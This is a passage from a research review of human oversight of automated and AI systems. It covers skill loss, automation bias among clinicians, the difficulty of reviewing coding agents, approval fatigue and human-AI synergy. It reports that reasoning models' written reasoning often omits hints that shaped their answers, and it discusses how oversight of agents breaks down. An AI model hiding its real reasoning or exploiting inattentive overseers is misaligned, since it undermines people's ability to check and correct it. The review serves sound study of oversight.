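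The reply shows that the control-room study did not test the central prediction. It does not supply the missing evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work settings. The reply also does not refute Jamieson and Skraaning's valid point that real plants and cockpits combine many automatic functions, which operators switch on and off separately, so it is often unclear what "more automation" would mean there.

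In a later air traffic experiment, which Wickens reported in 2021, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a system that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of faultless advice, the system recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Participants were markedly less successful at resolving conflicts on this first failure. This shows that experienced people also perform worse when advice fails. The experiment did not include a failure of less advanced automation, so it does not show whether they suffer more at higher degrees of automation.

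### Sharing a picture

A takeover often involves several people, who don't all need to know the same things. A surgeon has to know where the tumour is, an anaesthetist has to know how deeply the patient is asleep, and both have to know if the patient is losing blood. Endsley distinguishes team situation awareness, in which each member knows what their own job requires, from shared situation awareness, in which members have the same correct understanding of whatever their jobs have in common. Sending all the information to everyone can reduce both, because people then have to search for the few facts they need.

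Agreement between two team members is not enough, because both may be wrong in the same way. If only one is wrong, or they are wrong in different ways, a conversation can reveal the difference. If they make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to alert them, so it is the hardest error to find from inside the team.

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by stopping a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanking the screens and asking questions, such as how high one aircraft is relative to another. They then compare the answers with the values in the simulator. Endsley developed this method, called SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique). It gives an objective score, whereas people who rate their own awareness in questionnaires often don't know what they have missed. But SAGAT interrupts the task and is difficult to use outside a simulator.

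To measure shared awareness, researchers ask both team members the same questions about matters that concern them both and count how often both are right. Individual scores can't replace this count, because two people who each answer 80% of the questions correctly may both be right on the same 80%, or on as few as 60% (80% + 80% − 100%). When they aren't both right, giving the same wrong answer is a worse sign than giving different answers.

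According to Lacagnina, the copilot of flight 447 who was not flying did not immediately notice what his colleague was doing with the controls. He saw that the aircraft was climbing but not that his colleague was still pulling back on his sidestick. Each pilot of an A330 has a separate sidestick, and moving one does not move the other. At one point the copilot who was not flying took control, and his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so.

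### Awareness spread over people and tools

In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a rival account in which situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and no single person has all of it. Team members hold different information, and they use even the same fact for different purposes. Their pictures of the situation therefore need to be compatible, but not identical, so that each person can get the right information at the right time. Stanton's group studies this by mapping which information a team uses in each phase of a task and who or what holds it.

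The two accounts lead investigators to different explanations of an accident. Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Stanton applied the distributed view to flight 447 in 2016 and argued that blaming the pilots' lack of awareness was inappropriate. They argued that the combination of crew, cockpit and aircraft systems had lost awareness. The stall warning stopped during the stall, which fits their argument well because the equipment was not giving the pilots information they needed.

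Endsley objects that information in an instrument is not awareness until someone perceives and understands it. She has a better case than Stanton on the narrower question of takeover. While the autopilot works, much of the information that keeps the aircraft safe can stay in the equipment. Once the autopilot disconnects, a person needs that information too, and needs it quickly. Stanton's approach is useful before that happens because it shows designers which information would be lost with the autopilot.

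### What an AI would have to share

A person and an AI can only have compatible pictures of a situation if each can find out what information the other is using. According to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies committee that Endsley chaired, an AI teammate would need a model of the situation and of its own limits, and some understanding of what people are trying to do and what they already know. Otherwise it cannot tell which changes are important enough to interrupt people for.

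The committee distinguished transparency, which helps people follow what a system is doing now and what it will do next, from explainability, which gives reasons for an output after the fact. An explanation may help a radiologist who can spend five minutes on a film, but a pilot with 46 seconds needs transparency. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory had earlier applied Endsley's three levels to transparency, proposing that a machine should show its current goal and action, the reasoning behind them, and the outcome it expects, including how uncertain that outcome is.

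Transparency can help considerably. In the air traffic experiment, half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, so they could see whether a recommended climb would create a new conflict. These participants had better situation awareness, and the first wrong recommendation hurt their performance much less. The display also kept the full benefit of the automation while its advice was right, whereas reducing automation gives up some of that benefit. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", though he notes that the full comparison has not been done.

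That display showed the positions of the aircraft, which the controllers could use to judge the advice for themselves. Present-day AI systems often give a written account of their reasoning instead. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones. But a reader who relied on these accounts would often have been wrong about how the model reached its answer, without realizing it.

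People also need to know some things about an AI that they cannot see in any single case. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, discusses a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Sánchez observes that clinicians at the bedside can recognise an output that plainly contradicts what they see, but that routine use had not revealed the model's poor performance across patients. Shared awareness with an AI must therefore include recent figures on how often it has been right where people are using it.

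### Losing the skill

A correct picture of the situation is of little use to someone who can no longer do the task. This was the central point of Bainbridge's 1983 article. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need to be more skilled than an ordinary operator.

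Bainbridge applied the same argument to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who intervenes twice a year has few chances to use what she knows or learn more. She also needs time to work out the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. When automation fails suddenly, the operator doesn't have that time, and some systems act too fast for anyone to take over.

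Her most troubling point is that the next generation of operators will lack manual experience. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and the arrangement works partly because of the skills they acquired then. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same trend, with automation creating jobs in which operators have a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

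Later research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who said their thoughts wandered while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Passive supervision thus seems to reduce situation awareness in the short term and weaken the ability to form it in the long term.

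The records of flight 447 show how little practice a qualified pilot may get. In the previous six months, the copilot in the left seat had flown 204 hours but had made only 11 take-offs and nine landings. The autopilot normally flies during cruise, which makes up most of a long-haul flight. The BEA also found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. When the stall warning sounded, the pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose, as pilots typically learned to do near the ground. At 38,000 feet the only way out was to lower the nose, a skill he lacked mainly because nobody had taught it to him, rather than because he had lost it.

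### The endoscopists

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by using present-day AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may become cancerous).

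In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system. They compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the system, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for some patients but not others, the rate was 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth.

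The study did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so other changes over those months could have contributed. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods. The centres also performed many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have begun to search less actively because they had grown used to the AI's marks, and that habit might reverse quickly.

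Sánchez, who searched the medical literature in July and August 2026, classifies the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. None of the work he appraised establishes how large or lasting such a loss would be. There is stronger evidence that AI helps while it is running. It raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058.

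If those gains and the Polish loss all applied in one clinic, its patients would be better off on average as long as the AI ran in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. At a gain of 8.8 points, the break-even share is 6 / (6 + 8.8), or about 41%. The loss would fall on patients whose doctor had no AI that day, because it had broken down or the doctor was working at another hospital without it. Even with the AI running, doctors would be less able to catch the polyps it missed.

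Bainbridge's worry about the next generation has some support from research in education. In a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Compared with students who had no assistant, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results. Whether people learn while using an AI therefore depends on how much of the work they still do themselves.

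Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train in a simulator where that would be unsafe or too costly. Both give operators practice in situations that designers already understand. But she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need general strategies for working out what is wrong. After flight 447, the BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

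## How often do people catch the errors of today's AI?

Even people who have kept their skills can correct an AI system's errors only if they notice them. The classic experiments on noticing errors used simulated cockpits and aids that followed fixed rules. Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI systems that classify medical recordings, give advice in fluent prose or write software, and many of the participants do such work professionally.

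### An AI that got worse

Schlicker and colleagues had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. During the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was broken.

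Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others had to listen and commit to an answer first, and could then revise it. Requiring an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think for themselves before they rely on a machine.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly but only 58% of the last ten. Harder recordings cannot explain the fall, because the second group's answers before seeing the AI's verdict were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, and the group's final answers on them were less accurate than its first answers because people abandoned correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

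People who decided before seeing the AI's verdict did about as well overall as those who saw it first, but on the last ten recordings they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the other group. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

A calculation shows why the decline was hard to see. Suppose a physician is right on 75% of recordings alone and believes that the AI is right on 96%. If their errors are unrelated, she should expect the AI to be right and herself wrong on 24% of recordings (96% × 25%), and the reverse on 3% (4% × 75%). When they disagree, the odds are therefore eight to one in the AI's favor, and it is reasonable for her to defer to it. She could detect that the advertised accuracy was false only by counting disagreements,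 which she should expect on about three in every ten recordings. At the AI's true accuracy, she would meet three in the first ten recordings, four or five in the second ten, five in the third and seven or eight in the last. The first increase is too small to distinguish from chance, but someone keeping a tally would have noticed the last.

The participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that decided first, confidence in those first answers had fallen measurably by the third set of recordings, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall measurably until the fourth set. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement when they and the AI disagreed. The two declines differed more in timing than in size. Over the whole experiment, average confidence in the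 final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and average trust from 3.40 to 3.03.

Unlike in a real clinic, the participants had no patient in front of them and no other findings to consult. They were also not tired, hurried or busy with something else, which made the fault easier to notice than it would be in practice. The AI collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtle or come and go. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI's accuracy was zero, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The measure of unaided accuracy comes from only 24 people.

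### Wrong advice and trained people

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced professionals. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

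Training people to be critical of AI is an obvious response. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

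Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a scale covering both reasoning and diagnosis. Those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The group given errors had the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. That group's averages include the three cases where its advice was sound. If it did as well on those cases as the other group, it was right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong (2 × 76.1% − 90.5%). On that assumption, trained physicians often reached the right diagnosis despite the chatbot's errors, but wrong advice roughly quadrupled their rate of wrong diagnoses, from just under 10% to 38%.

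Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. Physicians might have done just as badly with the same false lead from a colleague or a referral letter. The objection is fair because the trial had no group that received the errors from a person, so it cannot show that people defer to machines in particular. But the objection matters less to a hospital that relies on physicians to catch an AI's errors, because that safeguard fails if physicians adopt the errors, even if they would have believed a colleague too.

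In trials of this kind, a physician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it without the AI's help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) could measure how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI listened and proposed diagnoses. In some consultations the physician saw the proposals, and in the others the system only recorded them.

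When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Most of the agreement with the AI's errors therefore seems to come from cases that mislead both people and software, which is why the arithmetic of two checks includes a positive covariance. The remaining 17 points could be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all consultations, the AI helped physicians include the right diagnosis in their top three, which they did 74.6% of the time with its proposals and 62.3% without them. The cases were deliberately difficult, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

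A pathology experiment avoided the problem by recording each expert's own judgement first. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. Their performance improved overall, but the researchers also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting the cases in which an expert had been right alone and then accepted wrong guidance. Earlier studies in other medical fields, counting the same way, found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% figure is much lower than those from the mammography study partly because it excludes errors the expert would have made anyway.

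Estimates on a scale also show how far advice moves people who don't adopt it completely. Researchers express this as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In many experiments, people move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's opinion. Rosbach and colleagues analysed the pathologists with a related statistical model and found that they gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate. Averaging the two estimates is sensible when they are independent and equally reliable. When the AI is badly wrong, averaging leaves part of its error in the final answer, even though the expert appears to have used her own judgement.

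The experts worked on half of the images under time pressure. This did not make them accept wrong guidance more often, but when they accepted it under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts depended less on the AI.

Larger experiments have used members of the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review commissioned by governments, cites one in which Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI's labels for data. Some only had to flag wrong labels, while others also had to correct them. Having to supply corrections made people more likely to accept wrong labels. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

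In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, along with a chatbot set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Access also made people more confident, even though the chatbot was often wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but did not eliminate the pattern.

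The physicians and pathologists also adopted some AI errors that they could have avoided alone, even though they were working on tasks from their own profession. People may rely on AI more readily when they are solving puzzles with little at stake, so studies that use such puzzles may overestimate this tendency.

### Checking work that someone else has done

In all these experiments the person could see the recording, image or puzzle that the AI had judged. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps by itself, is harder to check. A coding agent might read 30 files, change six of them, run some tests and report that it has finished. Because the reviewer didn't write the changes, she has to work out from the finished code what they are meant to do, what assumptions they depend on, and which unusual cases they miss.

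*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), divides the work of overseeing AI agents into four parts. Developers restrict what an agent may do before it starts, plan the task with it, watch it and stop it while it works, and review the result afterwards. They also use shortcuts. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

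Agents usually provide a record of their steps, but the record is only useful if people can find the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a standard list of the agent's actions missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that stated the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make matters worse by giving reviewers less reason to look again.

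In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced where people's reviews of AI-written code go wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect, which the check did not detect, in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

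Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most of the others had not simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or questioning the agent. The attempts failed at different points:

| Stage reached, of 71 silent defects | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
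| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop came between general checking and checking for a specific problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, nor would asking the agent to check its work without telling it what to look for. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to imagine how the code might be wrong. In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

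In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to tell whether they have found the errors.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only a hint. The evidence that people can improve is better. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Some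 of the gain may have come from practice.

The defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% across tasks, so 39% is not a general rate at which people catch an agent's errors. The researchers also planted the defects in short pieces of code, whereas a reviewer of a large program would have more places to look and less idea of what to expect.

### Approval fatigue

A developer can also try to control an agent by approving its actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the company's coding agent asked by default for permission before every file change and command. This keeps the developer in the loop but constantly interrupts her. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

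Many users avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users have at some point switched off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about system commands, and 25% of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. The company now lets another program decide on most actions, and says this is safer than how a typical user handles the requests. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it is right to compare the program with what people really approve rather than with an ideal reviewer.

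The blog post *Claude Code auto mode permission classifier* reports that, according to Anthropic, users approve 93% of permission requests. A high approval rate is little evidence by itself that users aren't reading the requests, though people often cite it as proof. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Distinguishing that reviewer from someone who clicks without looking requires knowing what share of the dangerous requests each of them stopped.

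Time sets a firmer limit than attention. If a proper check takes *m* minutes, one person can make at most 60/*m* of them in an hour. Suppose that 30 requests arrive in that hour:

| Minutes for a proper check | Checks possible in an hour | Share of 30 requests checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 120 | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 100% |
| 5 | 12 | 40% |
| 10 | 6 | 20% |

A reviewer might understand a simple command in half a minute, but a finished piece of code takes longer. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those times include instructing the agent and repairing the code, so checking alone took less. At five minutes each, the reviewer can examine 12 of the 30 pieces. If she approves the rest unread and finds 80% of the errors in those she examines, 68%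 of all errors get through (1 − 0.4 × 0.8).

The figures in the table also hold only if she does nothing else for the whole hour and never tires. If she supervises three agents, and each sends 30 requests an hour that take two minutes each to check, she has three hours of checking to do in one. Dividing her time equally gives her 40 seconds per request. Unless fewer requests reach her, most of her approvals will be a formality, however motivated she is.

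### What happened to code review

Software companies have the best records of what people do when AI produces more than they have time to check. Developers normally submit each change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company roughly reached that goal ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

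The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The requests also became larger. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
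| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These percentages changed because the amount of code grew much faster than the amount of careful review, not because people did less careful review in total. The number of pull requests on which a person commented rose by about two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39 = 1.67), roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. Meanwhile, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11).

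Silent approvals and comments are inexact measures of care, because a reviewer can read thoroughly without commenting or leave a trivial comment. The effect on quality is also uncertain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught errors that people would have caught before, or those errors may still be in the program, undetected.

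This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it. Results vary more in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses open-source projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people accounted for it. A person reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors whom the paper classes as "fleet operators", but their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use.

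When people do review AI-written code, they sometimes give it more scrutiny than code written by other people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code by other people. At the company with 802 developers, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-written requests received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Reviewers may have been more suspicious, or may have needed the time to understand code whose author could not explain it from memory.

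### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Employers could solve a shortage of time by hiring more reviewers, but another problem would remain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent requires attention, an understanding of the situation and skill in the task, and that working with agents for long weakens all three.

They argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that checking only the final output misses many errors, so a person must follow the agent while it works. But it produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than she can read them, and usually asks her to approve an action without showing her how it fits into the overall task. She then relies on quick judgements, such as whether the explanation sounds fluent. She also loses practice at the task, as Bainbridge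 warned, so by the time a rare and serious error occurs, she is less able to recognise it than when she started.

Mitchell and colleagues then raise a problem that did not arise with autopilots. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If a tired overseer approves whatever is short and confident, and a developer counts her approvals as successes, training will favour that kind of output over output that invites scrutiny. The next overseer's task is then harder, and her approvals are even weaker evidence that the output is correct. This can happen whenever developers treat approval as a measure of correctness, even if none of them intend it.

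Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise a series of actions that is still under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to get used to them. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues respond that explanations need an attentive reader and can themselves be wrong. The third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven, and point out that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make the systems worse.

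The paper presents no new data, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. Good evidence supports the claim that agents produce more than people can review. The claim about skill rests partly on the study of endoscopists, whose findings are uncertain, and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which did not test oversight. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of comments the typical reviewer wrote held steady for months while the load doubled. This looks more like a fixed capacity than a declining one, although the comments could have become less perceptive.

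In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. One might expect the opposite if working with agents made people worse overseers. Experienced users also let the agent work without asking for approval more often. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic explains both differences as a change of method, from approving each action in advance (being in the loop) to letting the agent proceed and stepping in when something looks wrong (being on the loop).

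The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically, stressing that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The figures are consistent with both interpretations. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruptions does not mean more supervision overall. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. And people who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

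Interruptions also don't show whether the person had a good reason to stop the agent, or how many errors she missed. Dissanayake and colleagues could count missed errors in their experiment. People who often used AI agents were neither better nor worse than others at fixing silent defects, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 36. Programming skill did make a difference, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

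## When do a person and an AI together beat the AI alone?

A person who oversees an AI corrects some of its errors but sometimes overrules it when it is right. The two together do better than the AI alone if the corrections outweigh the mistaken overrides. Well over a hundred experiments have measured this, and a simple count of overrides explains much of their results.

### The average over many experiments

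Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because some experiments counted correct answers and others rated quality or measured error, the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

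Suppose that doctors working alone average 70 correct diagnoses out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If g is 0.64, doctors with an AI average 76.4. If g is −0.23, the average falls by 2.3. These figures omit a small correction that keeps small experiments from exaggerating the effect. The same gain in correct diagnoses produces a larger g when the doctors differ less in skill, so g shows the direction and rough size of an effect but not how many patients benefit.

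On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy, since people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, such as "genuine" or "fake". In tasks where people created open-ended content, such as text, average synergy was +0.19, but with only 34 results this could be due to chance.

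Most of the AI systems in these experiments could only classify or predict. To find out whether generative AI had changed the results, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Augmentation was 0.53. Only 54 experiments, which supplied 171 of the results, also tested the AI alone, and synergy in these was −0.35. When eight experiments with unusual results were left out, synergy was −0.20.

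The margins of error around the old and new estimates overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that pairs have fallen further behind. But more capable AI has not produced synergy by itself either. The update also casts some doubt on the 2024 review's finding of a clear gain from pairing where people were stronger than the AI. In the newer experiments, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger.

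The update needs more caution than an ordinary review because AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, judging whether they qualified and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step themselves and had an agent built on a different family of models recheck 30 papers per step. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Even so, up to about 10% of all papers could contain such errors when a check of 30 finds none, and models from different families can make the same mistakes.

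The evidence also has gaps. The update covers only peer-reviewed work in English. Smaller experiments showed larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished. More than 90% of the update's results can't be used to measure synergy because nobody tested the AI alone.

### Birds and hotel reviews

An experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows how much the relative ability of the person and the AI can matter. Participants from the same pool used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including identifying birds in photographs and spotting fake hotel reviews. The last column below adds a calculated score, which a pair could reach if it always chose the right answer when either member had it and if their errors were unrelated.

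| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Perfect choice between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

The room for improvement over the better member of each pair was almost the same in both tasks, at 14 points for birds and 15 for reviews. People working with the AI gained nine of those points on birds but scored four points below the AI alone on reviews. On these assumptions, both pairs together knew enough to do much better, but only the people judging birds could tell whose answer to use.

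Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This is plausible for the reviews, since someone who is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question does only slightly better than chance and has little basis for overruling the AI. It remains a hypothesis, because recognising birds differs from detecting lies in many other ways.

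### Counting overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly what a pair must do to achieve synergy. For example, a doctor answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows an injury, forms her own judgement, sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. We assume for now that she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it.

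Her final answer can then differ from the AI's only if they disagreed and she kept to her own view. If the AI was wrong, her override turns a wrong answer into a right one. If the AI was right, her override does the reverse. In all other cases she gives the same answer as the AI, so those cases cannot make the pair better or worse than the AI alone. It follows that

pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

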